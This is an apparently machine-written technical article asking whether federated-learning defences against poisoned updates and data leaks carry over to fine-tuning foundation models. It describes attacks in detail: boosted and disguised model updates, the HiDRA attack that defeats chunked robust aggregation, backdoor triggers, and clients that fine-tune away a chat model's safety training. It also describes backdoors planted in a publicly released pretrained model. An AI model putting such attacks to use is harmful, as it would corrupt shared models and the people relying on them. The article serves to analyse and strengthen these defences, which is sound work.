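# Do defences built for small federated models work on foundation models?

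## How federated training works and what its defences do

Federated learning lets many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, where the useful data is what people type and photograph, much of it private.

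Because participants keep their data to themselves, whoever combines their changes to the model cannot inspect the data behind them, so a dishonest participant can send a change that damages the model. A change computed from private data can also reveal some of that data. Since about 2017 researchers have built defences against both problems, mostly testing them on models with under about 10 million parameters. Participants now use the same procedure to adapt language models with billions of parameters. It is much less clear whether the defences still work at that size, and the answer depends on how each one operates.

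### One round with ten clients

Take ten hospitals that want a shared model for sorting clinical notes by urgency. Each hospital is a client, a party that trains on its own data. A server, which a contractor might run, combines their work. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters w to all ten clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own notes. For a batch b of notes it computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and takes a small step the other way: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this for every batch, often in several passes over the data.
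3. Client k ends up with parameters wₖ and sends the server its update, Δₖ = wₖ − w.
4. The server combines the ten updates into a new w, and the next round starts.

Systems with thousands of phones pick a random fraction of the clients for each round. With ten hospitals everybody can take part.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues proposed it, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list it as the rule in widest use:

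w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total across all clients. (Averaging the ten models wₖ with the same weights gives the same result, because the weights add up to one.) If nine hospitals hold 100 notes each and the tenth holds 1,100, each of the nine gets a weight of 5% and the tenth gets 55%. The server cannot count the notes itself, so it has to use the number the tenth hospital reports.

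McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this effect, so every client begins the round from the same w.

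FedAvg contains no defence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant can dictate the result of any fixed weighted sum. With ten equal weights, an attacker who wants the combined update to equal some vector U sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine updates. This requires knowing the other nine, but sending just 10U brings the combined update close to U when the honest updates are small. Attackers do scale up their updates this way, which is usually called boosting.

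### Fine-tuning a foundation model in rounds

A foundation model is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others adapt to their own tasks. Large language models are the usual example. Few clients have the resources to train one from scratch, so federated work on language models is mostly fine-tuning, in which clients train a pretrained model a little further (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, *Federated Large Language Models*, 2025).

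Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so each client's update is as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, every client has to upload 14 gigabytes per round. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and even at 1 megabyte per second the upload would take almost four hours. Unsurprisingly, Jiang and colleagues find little research on full fine-tuning in federated settings.

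The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for ordinary, non-federated fine-tuning. A language model consists largely of weight matrices W, each of which turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks. Training changes only A and B. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins as the developer left it.

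*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8. Full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers in that matrix, while LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, and cut the file that training produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA does not always reduce quality. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, their LoRA version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained 4.7 million parameters and averaged 91.3, against 91.1 for full fine-tuning.

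The federated round hardly changes. Clients send A and B (together, the LoRA adapter) instead of a full-length update, and the server averages each and sends the result back. However, multiplying the averaged B and A does not give the average of the clients' changes to the model, BA. Suppose that A and B are single numbers, that one client arrives at A = 1 and B = 1, and that another arrives at A = −1 and B = −1. Both clients have BA = 1, so both would make the same change to the model, but the server averages the A's to 0 and the B's to 0, and the shared model does not change. Clients start each round from the same A and B, so the real error is usually smaller than this, but it does not disappear.

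### Who attacks, and what for

The first adversary is a malicious client, which controls its own data, its own training and whatever it sends. Papers call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. Several can collude. Every participant receives the shared model, as Li, Guo and colleagues point out in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), so an attacker can normally study it. The attacker may or may not also know the server's combination rule. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, called an adaptive attack, is a harder test of that defence.

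Some attackers only want to ruin the model, and corrupting the data on a few machines may be enough. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split a set of handwritten digits across 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, even though the two machines followed the training procedure and sent no extreme values.

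A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker picked whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as an odd phrase in a clinical note. Accuracy on clean inputs stays almost the same, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Researchers score backdoors by attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Attackers can also target the safety training that makes chat models refuse dangerous requests. A client that fine-tunes on examples of complying with such requests can push the shared model towards answering them.

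For any of these aims, the attacker can corrupt the training data and then train honestly (data poisoning), or write the update directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning lets the attacker disguise the update more finely. In the Little Is Enough attack, as Li and colleagues describe it, the colluding clients first train normally, then compute the mean and standard deviation of their honest updates, and send the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The result can fall within the normal spread of honest updates.

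The people who run the server may also be adversaries who want the clients' data. Most work assumes that they follow the training procedure but try to learn what they can from the updates they receive. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls this adversary semi-honest, and distinguishes it from a malicious one who breaks the procedure to get at the data. How much a server can learn depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues note in a footnote that if a model's inputs are simple word counts and the client sends the full gradient, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. Recovering data from deeper networks is harder, but can be attempted with gradient inversion, which searches for training data that would have produced the update the server received. Membership inference has the more modest aim of finding out whether a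 given record was in the training data, though even that can reveal too much about a hospital patient.

A curious client sees less, because it receives only the combined model. But it can subtract the old model from the new one and remove its own contribution, which leaves the weighted sum of the other clients' updates. That sum blends nine updates if there are ten clients, but if there are only two, it is exactly the other client's update.

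### Defences against poisoned updates

Most of these defences replace FedAvg with a rule that limits the effect of a few bad updates, an approach called robust aggregation. Here, n is the number of clients and f is the largest number of malicious clients that the server is set up to tolerate.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, builds on the idea that honest updates lie near one another. The server gives each update i a score,

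s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. Krum keeps the one update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum keeps the m updates with the lowest scores and averages them. With ten clients and f = 2, each score adds up six squared distances. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score counted all the distances, one attacker could send an update far away to drag the centre of the whole group towards it, and an accomplice could place an update exactly at that false centre and win.

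The original proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so ten clients may include at most three malicious ones. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with noise that is small relative to the true gradient. For n = 10 and f = 2, the paper's formula limits the typical honest error to less than one sixth of the gradient's length. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the version of Multi-Krum described above, which scores the updates once and keeps the best m, is also robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They showed that if n > 2f and m is at most n − f, Multi-Krum's output differs from the honest average by at most a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread.

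The coordinate median and the trimmed mean ignore distances between whole updates and treat each parameter separately. Suppose that for one parameter the ten clients send

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 40 and 40.

The plain mean is 8.8 and the median is 1.05. The trimmed mean drops a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops the two highest and two lowest values and also comes to 1.05. Yin and colleagues proved error bounds for both the median and the trimmed mean when fewer than half the machines are malicious. The trimmed mean also needs a β at least as large as the malicious share, so setting it requires some idea of that share, which the median doesn't need. Both proofs rely on all the machines' data coming from the same distribution. The proof for the median also requires that the honest gradients not be too skewed, and the proof for the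 trimmed mean requires that they not have heavy tails, which is the stricter condition.

Norm clipping lets every client take part but caps the length of its update at a bound M:

Δₖ → Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

If the clipping threshold M is 1, the server scales an update of length 10 down to length 1 and leaves an update of length 0.5 unchanged. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) explains that clipping can help because boosted attacks tend to produce long updates. It therefore helps only to the extent that an attack needs a long update to do harm, and only if the server can find an M that stops attackers without badly weakening honest clients' updates. The paper assumes the attacker knows M, so the attacker can always send an update just within the limit. It also describes a variant called weak differential privacy, in which the server adds a little random noise after clipping.

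Clustering filters look for a main group of updates and discard the rest. FLAME groups updates by direction with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to a bound calculated from the lengths of that round's updates, and adds Gaussian noise. *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors that a single client can plant, tests FLAME with the cluster size set to n − f, where n is the number of clients and f = 2. With ten clients, the main group would have to contain eight. The filter works if honest updates form one dense group and malicious ones fall outside it, but an honest update from a hospital with unusual patients may fall outside it too.

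A server with some clean data of its own can do without an honest majority. This is the approach of FLTrust. The server trains on a small trusted dataset in each round and obtains a reference update Δ₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if that cosine is negative:

tₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

The server then rescales every update to the length of Δ₀, which removes the benefit of boosting, and averages the updates using the trust scores as weights. This defence works only if the clean dataset resembles the clients' training data closely enough for Δ₀ to point in a useful direction, but federated learning is meant for cases where the server does not have such data.

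### Defences against leaks

Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a provable limit on what the result reveals about one record or one client. A randomised training procedure T satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in that one record or client, and for any set R of possible results,

P[T(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[T(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, the presence of one client can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so a guarantee with a large ε is weak. The standard way to protect whole clients, described in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), is to clip each update to a fixed length and then add Gaussian noise to the weighted average. Clipping limits how far one client can move the average, and the noise hides a movement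 of that size. The same steps also weaken poisoned updates, but when the paper tested them against its own backdoor, they worked only at settings that badly hurt the model's accuracy on its main task.

If the server adds the noise, the published model is safe to share, but clients must trust the server because it sees their individual updates first. If each client adds noise before sending its update, nobody has to trust the server, but the model loses more accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) used the weak variant from the poisoning literature against backdoors and concludes that its noise gives participants no reasonable privacy protection, so this variant belongs in neither group.

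Compression means sending less of the update, for instance only its largest entries, or every entry at lower precision. Its first purpose was to save bandwidth. The hope on the privacy side is that the discarded part is the part a reconstruction would have needed. That is an empirical bet about particular attacks, without a guarantee. (An update with most of its entries missing is sparse in what the client sends. LoRA is sparse in what the client trains, which is a different matter.)

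Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks like noise to the server, but the random vectors cancel when it adds the messages up. This works only if enough clients take part and not too many of them collude with the server. If nine of the ten hospitals hand over their updates, the server can subtract them from the sum to get the tenth. The protocol also doesn't limit what the server can learn from the sum itself. McMahan and colleagues expected the sum of many gradients from a dense network to be harder to attack than a single gradient, but still not safe.

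Secure aggregation also interferes with the poisoning defences because it hides individual updates from the server. Multi-Krum has to compare those updates, the median has to sort them, and FLTrust has to measure their angles. Combining secure aggregation with these defences takes special cryptography. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes a scheme that does this for Multi-Krum, and like Krum it requires more than 2*f* + 2 clients if *f* of them are malicious. Without such a scheme, designers have to choose between defending against malicious clients and defending against a curious server.

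## The argument that the defences will not carry over

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Learning with Foundation Models*, argued that most defences against poisoning would stop working once clients trained foundation models. They also predicted that some attacks would stop working, and that the simplest privacy defences would still work. Their paper is a literature survey, so they based these predictions on how each method works, and they qualified most of them with "might".

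### How small the early models were

Traditional federated learning typically used models with fewer than 10 million parameters, according to Ren and colleagues. The largest model in the original FedAvg experiments was a text network with about 5 million. FedProx and SCAFFOLD are two well-known modifications of FedAvg for clients whose data differ. The largest model had about 2 million parameters in the FedProx experiments and just under 5 million in the SCAFFOLD experiments. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 1,400 times as large as the FedAvg network. Ren and colleagues think this gap might cast doubt on whether the old techniques are practical for foundation models, and they call for experiments.

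One exception was LotteryFL, a method for training only part of a network, which ran on a model with 138 million parameters in 2020. At the other extreme, the survey lists SoteriaFL, which combines differential privacy with compression, at 50,000 parameters in 2022. The survey's list of model sizes includes no poisoning defences, so it supports the 10 million figure only for federated learning in general.

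A large model can also have a small update. If a client put the rank-8 adapters from the earlier example on two matrices in each of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it would train 64 × 65,536 numbers, or about 4.2 million. That is fewer than the FedAvg text network had in 2016. A defence that uses only the updates may therefore have no more numbers to process than it did with small models.

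### Why filters and clean datasets might fail

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean work best when honest updates resemble one another. Ren and colleagues doubt that honest updates to a foundation model will be similar, because clients may fine-tune it on very different tasks or kinds of data. The updates could then lie so far apart that they become "geometrically incomparable".

An extreme case shows what would go wrong. Eight hospitals send honest updates of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Two attackers send identical updates, also of length 1 and at right angles to the honest ones. The squared distance between any two different updates is then 2. With n = 10 and f = 2, Krum scores each update by adding up its six smallest squared distances to the others, and picks the update with the lowest score. Every honest update scores 6 × 2 = 12. Each attacker's update scores 0 + 5 × 2 =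 10, because its distance to the other attacker's update is zero, so Krum picks an attacker's update.

This is consistent with the original proof for Krum, which requires the differences between honest updates to be small relative to the true gradient. In this example, they are larger than the average honest update. Updates from clients working on the same task normally share a direction, so they are closer together than in the example. Ren and colleagues cite no measurement of how closely real fine-tuning resembles this extreme case. They even list foundation models' ability to cope with differences between clients as a reason to use them in federated learning.

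Sometimes the server cannot compare updates directly because their dimensions differ. Clients with weak hardware may train adapters of lower rank, and a server cannot subtract a matrix A with four rows from one with eight. In their discussion of efficiency, Ren and colleagues describe two methods for handling this. HetLoRA pads the smaller adapters with zeros, while FlexLoRA computes each client's product BA before combining the updates. They don't discuss how either method affects a distance-based filter.

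Their other objection to these filters is the computation and memory they require. The server computes a distance between every pair of client updates, which means 45 distances for ten clients and 4,950 for a hundred. With full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, each distance is computed over 7 billion numbers, and the server has to store or stream ten updates of 14 gigabytes each. With the adapters above, each distance is computed over 4.2 million numbers. The objection is therefore much stronger for full fine-tuning, which few federated projects attempt.

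A server can avoid comparing clients with one another if it tests each update on clean validation data and keeps those that improve the model most. Ren and colleagues see three problems with this:

- Researchers do not agree on how to measure the performance of a foundation model, so it is unclear what the validation set should contain.
- An honest client with an unusual task may do badly on it.
- The server has to run a very large model on the whole set once for every client.

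They think schemes like FLTrust, which also rely on clean data, have the same weaknesses. The second problem seems the most serious because it grows with the variety of tasks. Ten hospitals that all sort notes by urgency could probably agree on a few hundred test notes, whatever the size of the model.

Backdoor scanners inspect a finished model, typically by taking one output class at a time and searching for a small change to the input that pushes many examples into that class. An unusually small change suggests a planted trigger. A digit classifier has only ten classes to search, but Ren and colleagues imagine image tasks with millions, for which they consider the search intractable. A chat model has no fixed list of classes, so a scanner would first need some other definition of the behaviour it is looking for.

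The survey is inconsistent on this point. The chapter on trustworthiness calls outlier filters "not compatible" with federated foundation models. A later chapter on lessons learned recommends the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) to limit malicious clients, without explaining why the earlier objections no longer apply.

### What should get harder for attackers

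Ren and colleagues expect that attackers will struggle to ruin a large model outright. Advanced attacks of this kind find the most damaging training examples by repeatedly training a stand-in model, which takes too much computation with a foundation model. The researchers add that clients with different tasks make it harder for an attack to stop the shared model from learning.

The argument about computation covers only attacks that need such a search. The survey also describes the Gaussian attack, in which a client sends random parameters, which takes almost no computation at any model size. Under plain FedAvg, a client can also scale up an arbitrary update until it dominates the average. So the prediction looks wrong for a server with no defence. It is more plausible for a server that at least clips updates, because an attacker then has to do damage with a small update.

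Ren and colleagues consider membership inference attacks that use shadow models, which are imitations of the victim's model. The attacker trains several, each on a known part of some dataset, and records how each one responds to examples that were or were not in its training data. The attacker then trains a classifier on these records and applies it to the victim's model. Training several imitations of a foundation model is impractical for most attackers, and the survey adds that outsiders often cannot see the model's parameters. This second obstacle is weak in federated learning, because participants normally receive the shared model.

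The authors concede that membership inference against language models can work without shadow models, and conclude that the threat remains. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning*, describe a more direct attack by a malicious server, in which certain neurons activate only if a target pattern is present in the client's data. The client's gradient then reveals whether the pattern was there.

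Ren and colleagues make a similar concession. They expect data reconstruction to take substantial resources at this size but still be feasible, partly because carefully written prompts can make a model repeat private training data. Extracting data with prompts differs from gradient inversion because the attacker reads the model's output and doesn't need a client's update. Evidence that prompts extract training data therefore doesn't show that gradient inversion works on large models.

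### Why differential privacy and compression might survive

Ren and colleagues call differential privacy and compression promising for foundation models because both are simple and flexible. Neither depends on honest clients being similar, because a client can clip an update, add noise to it or drop its smallest entries whatever the task.

But a method can be applied and still not produce a useful model. If the noise in each parameter has standard deviation σ, the noise vector typically has length σ√d, where d is the number of trained parameters. This length is about 2,200σ for d = 5 million and about 84,000σ for d = 7 billion. Clipping holds the length of the update fixed, so the noise grows relative to the update as clients train more parameters. Training only an adapter with 4.2 million parameters reduces the length of the noise vector to about 2,000σ.

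LoRA adds a complication, because the model multiplies the two noisy matrices. If N_A and N_B are the noise in A and B, the product is

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A

The last term multiplies noise by noise. FFA-LoRA, which Ren and colleagues also cover, removes this term by freezing A and training only B, so N_A is zero.

They are less hopeful about homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted numbers, which they say cannot run efficiently on large foundation models. Li, Ye and colleagues say the same about it and about secure multi-party computation, and agree that differential privacy fits most ways of training a small set of parameters. Whether clients send 4.2 million numbers or 7 billion should matter for encryption too.

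### Poison that arrives with the pretrained model

Li and Wang (2024), in *Assessing Robustness, Privacy, and Fairness in Federated Learning Integrated with Foundation Models*, warn that an attacker who never joins the training could fine-tune a foundation model on poisoned instructions and release it publicly. If the server then starts training from that model, comparing client updates cannot solve the problem, because every client begins with the backdoor.

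The clients are honest and train on clean data, so their updates look normal. In each round the server computes

w_new = w + R(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

where R is the combination rule. Multi-Krum, the median and FLTrust all work on the updates Δ, but here the poison is in w. Even a perfect rule would only add clean updates to a poisoned model. The backdoor disappears only if honest fine-tuning happens to erase it, and Li and Wang point to earlier work in which such poison survived.

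They describe a second route for systems in which clients ask a shared language model to generate synthetic training data. A single compromised client sends prompts that make this model produce poisoned examples for the other clients too. This route requires a shared model whose responses to one client are affected by another client's prompts, and ordinary federated fine-tuning doesn't include one.

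Neither route requires a model with billions of parameters, since a small pretrained model can also contain a backdoor. The change is that almost everyone now starts from a model that somebody else trained. The argument doesn't contradict the guarantees of robust aggregation, which only cover malicious updates. To protect against a backdoor in the starting model, the server has to check that model before the first round.

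### How later papers treat the argument

The survey by Ren and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Communications Surveys & Tutorials* in March 2025. A month earlier, four of them had joined a larger group to publish a list of open problems (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025). *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* names privacy attacks and the theft of data or models as the two primary security threats. Robust aggregation is not among the ten problems. The authors don't withdraw the earlier argument, but they no longer give it much prominence.

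In a 2026 revision of their survey, Li, Ye and colleagues write that the effectiveness of robust aggregation "has yet to be explored" for federated foundation models, which is more cautious than predicting that it will fail. Safe-FedLLM repeats the part of the original argument about adapter updates, and TinyGuard repeats the part about the computation needed to compare long updates. Both papers propose new defences.

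### Three claims and ten predictions

The argument that the defences will fail combines three claims that need separate tests. One is that the model or the update is too large (scale). Another is that honest clients differ too much (heterogeneity). These two are easy to confuse because a researcher who moves from a small image classifier to a language model usually changes the tasks and the clients' data as well as the model's size. But hospitals with different patients would send different updates at any model size.

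The remaining claim concerns sparsity. Ren and colleagues discuss it as a way to save computation and bandwidth and do not present it as a reason for defences to fail, but such a case exists for each of its three forms:

- **Few parameters trained.** Different adapters can have the same effect. The earlier clients with A = B = 1 and A = B = −1 agree on the change to the model, yet a server that compares A and B directly sees opposite updates.
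- **Few parameters sent.** If each client sends only its largest entries and these fall in different places, most clients contribute zero to any given parameter. The coordinate median is then zero almost everywhere, and the model hardly learns.
- **Few parameters active.** A mixture-of-experts model routes each input to a few of its subnetworks, called experts. If only three of ten clients have data that reaches a certain expert, the median over all ten is zero for its parameters. If the server takes the median over just those three, two attackers among them can control the result.

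The predictions below put these arguments in a form that experiments can test. Prediction 3 follows from the sparsity argument above, prediction 10 comes from Li and Wang, and the rest restate claims by Ren and colleagues.

1. With equally varied client data, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the median protect foundation models less well than small models.
2. At a fixed model size, these rules get worse as honest clients become more different.
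3. They also get worse when clients train, send or activate only a small part of the parameters.
4. Comparing updates takes up a large share of the time or memory that a training round needs.
5. Defences that rely on clean server data reject honest clients whose tasks the data does not cover.
6. Backdoor scanners that search class by class are unusable on general-purpose models.
7. Malicious clients rarely manage to ruin a foundation model outright.
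8. Membership inference with shadow models is impractical against foundation models.
9. Differential privacy and compression still protect clients' data at an acceptable cost in accuracy.
10. A backdoor in the pretrained model survives fine-tuning by honest clients, and defences that inspect updates do not detect it.

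## What proofs and calculations say about robust aggregation

Arithmetic can settle parts of these predictions before anyone trains a model. The guarantees of a robust aggregation rule depend, in different ways, on the size of an update, the number of clients that change a given parameter and the differences between honest clients.

### Why honest updates lie further apart in larger models

Suppose that every honest client would send the same update g if it had unlimited data. Its limited data adds independent random noise, with standard deviation s, to each of the d parameters. For a single parameter, the difference between two clients then has variance 2s². Over d parameters the expected squared distance is 2ds², so

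‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖ ≈ s√(2d)

With millions of parameters, the distances between honest clients are nearly equal. If the noise is normally distributed and the model has 5 million parameters, they vary by only about 0.03%.

An attacker can use this spread to avoid detection. If it sends g + v, its distance from an honest update is about √(‖v‖² + ds²). As long as the shift v is no longer than s√d, the attacker is no further from the honest clients than they are from one another, so distance alone gives a filter no basis for rejecting it. The attacker can also put the entire shift into one parameter, moving it by up to s√d, even though honest clients differ on that parameter by only about s.

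In the comparison below, the clients add rank-32 adapters to two matrices in each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, which has about 6.7 billion parameters.

| What the clients train | d | Distance between honest updates | Longest hidden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg text network | 5 million | 3,160s | 2,240s |
| Rank-32 adapter | 16.8 million | 5,790s | 4,100s |
| All parameters | 6.7 billion | 115,800s | 81,900s |

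The spread is 37 times as large under full fine-tuning as in the small network, but only 1.8 times as large with the adapter. Adapters therefore remove most of the problem caused by size alone.

El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that the robust rules of the time left attackers leeway that grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of model parameters. They proposed a rule called Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a set of updates, then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter. This stops an attacker from hiding a large shift in a single parameter, because the leeway there shrinks to the order of 1/√d of the honest updates' total spread. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so with ten clients it tolerates only one, while Krum tolerates three.

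The √d argument assumes that s stays the same as the model grows, but it may not. Noise in an update falls with the square root of the number of examples used to compute it. To keep honest updates as close together as in the small network, each client would need 3.4 times as many examples for the adapter and 1,340 times as many for full fine-tuning. Many clients could realistically meet the requirement for the adapter, but almost none could for full fine-tuning. Norm clipping also limits the spread, since two updates of length at most M cannot be more than 2M apart, whatever d is.

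Krum's proof requires the spread to be small relative to the length of g. No formula gives this ratio for a real language model, so it has to be measured.

### A stronger result for simple models

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved something more drastic about linear and logistic regression. In his setting, training combines the gradients of individual data points, using either a clipped mean or the geometric median. Both rules prevent a minority of poisoned points from pushing the combined gradient arbitrarily far. But suppose that the model has D parameters and that there are H honest points and P poisoned ones. If

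D ≥ 169 H² / P²

then attackers can pick any model they like and make it a point where training gets stuck. Limiting the damage to each gradient does not limit the damage to the finished model.

This is because, in many dimensions, random honest gradients are almost at right angles to one another and to the direction in which the model should move. Hoang shows that if every honest gradient is scaled to length 1, their expected average has a length of at most 12/√D. The expected sum of H honest gradients therefore has a length of at most 12H/√D, while P poisoned gradients of length 1 that point the same way have a sum of length P. The attackers can cancel the expected honest sum once D reaches 144H²/P², and a safety margin in the proof raises 144 to 169.

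The threshold is 1.7 million parameters if about 1% of the data is poisoned, and 2,704 if 20% is. A rank-32 adapter has far more parameters than either threshold, but the theorem doesn't apply to it directly because it assumes that honest inputs point in all directions equally often, which isn't true of text data. The main version also needs at least 6,272 D ln D honest points, where D is the number of parameters. That is about 134 million points when D is 2,704, although Hoang describes a variant for smaller datasets. Federated clients also average over many examples before they send anything, which cancels much of the noise that the argument relies on.

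The result supports training fewer parameters when some of the data may be poisoned. In Hoang's experiments with linear classifiers on images of digits and clothing, adding parameters made the model more expressive but also more vulnerable to attack.

### Rules whose error bound does not contain d

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so an attacker can gain a little on every one of them. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the worst-case errors of several rules, where the error is the distance between the rule's output and the honest average. Let q be the share of attackers, and let σ_max² be the variance of honest updates in the direction where they vary most. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error can reach

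- √(qd) · σ_max for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median
- √q · σ_max for a stronger family of rules that look at whole updates

The stronger rules work because attackers cannot move an average without increasing the variance in some direction. To shift the average by b, two of ten clients have to place their updates 5b away from the honest average, which adds 4b² to the variance in that direction. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes or down-weights the updates furthest out in that direction. It repeats this until the largest variance is small enough. Any remaining attackers can shift the average only a little, and the limit on that shift has no factor of √d.

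Finding that direction takes a lot of computation if the server works with all pairs of parameters. Published implementations therefore cut each update into chunks, often of 1,000 parameters, and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues proved that this brings the factor √d back, because small errors in the chunks accumulate. If each of c chunks has an error of length e, the total error is e√c. For chunks of 1,000 parameters, √c is about 71 for the small network, 130 for the adapter and 2,600 for the full model.

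HiDRA, an attack that exploits this weakness, cut accuracy from over 80% to under 10% in several tests where 20% of clients were attackers. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5% in the same setup. These tests used small models, so the gap between proof and implementation is not limited to models with billions of parameters.

RandEigen, the rule in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025), compresses each update instead of splitting it into chunks. It replaces the update with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, which approximately preserves the distances between updates. At the accuracy the paper uses, the list has about 100 ln d numbers, or roughly 1,660 for the adapter and 2,260 for the full model. The server looks for the direction in which the compressed updates vary most, then removes the suspicious clients'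 full updates. It stops when the largest variance stops changing, so it does not need the variance of the honest updates in advance.

RandEigen was also tested on BERT, an early language model with a reported 2²⁷ (about 134 million) parameters. Four of the 20 clients ran the HiDRA attack during fine-tuning for sentiment analysis. Accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen, against 43.7% and 47.1% with two chunked rules. This is encouraging, but the timings are odd. The chunked rules took about 37 seconds per step both on BERT and on an image network with roughly 2¹⁸ parameters, although BERT should produce about 500 times as many chunks. Either the server filtered only part of BERT's update or something else differed between the two setups, so the timings are weak evidence of how running time grows with model size.

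The proof for RandEigen also has limits that matter for small federations. It covers attacker shares of up to 1/12, and one attacker among ten clients is already more. (In their experiments the rule kept working up to a share of about a third.) The proven error is at most

√20 · (2/q + 2) · σ_max

which comes to about 116σ_max at q = 1/12. Oddly, the bound gets worse as the attackers get fewer, so it is probably far from tight.

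Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that σ_max may depend on d, so a bound without d in it can still grow with the model. If 100 honest clients have independent noise in every parameter, their noise vectors are almost at right angles, and the largest variance among their updates is about ds²/100. So σ_max is about 224s for the small network, 410s for the adapter and 8,200s for the full model, again growing with √d. The average of the 100 honest updates strays from g by about the same distance by chance. The stronger rules therefore keep the attackers' influence in proportion to ordinary sampling noise. That is a good guarantee, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round, whereas sampling noise changes direction and largely cancels.

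### What the server has to compute

With a hundred clients, Multi-Krum computes the squared distance between the updates in each of 4,950 pairs, going through all d parameters each time. A spectral method, which finds the direction of greatest variance, may instead start from the d × d covariance matrix of the parameters.

| What the clients train | Steps for all distances, 100 clients | Size of a d × d table, two bytes per entry |
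|---|---|---|
| FedAvg text network | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 50 terabytes |
| Rank-32 adapter | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ | 560 terabytes |
| All parameters | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 90 million terabytes |

Even the largest number of steps is feasible. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). At 6.7 billion parameters, computing all 4,950 distances therefore takes about as many operations as training one client's model on 2,500 tokens, or a few pages of text. Memory is a bigger problem, since 100 full updates take up 1.3 terabytes. Adapters of 34 megabytes each remove that problem. On these figures, prediction 4 fails for adapters, and for full fine-tuning it concerns storage much more than computation.

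The d × d table is impractical at every size listed. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core when d is 10,000. The time for exact methods grows with d³, so the same calculation would take almost 600 years for the small network from 2016.

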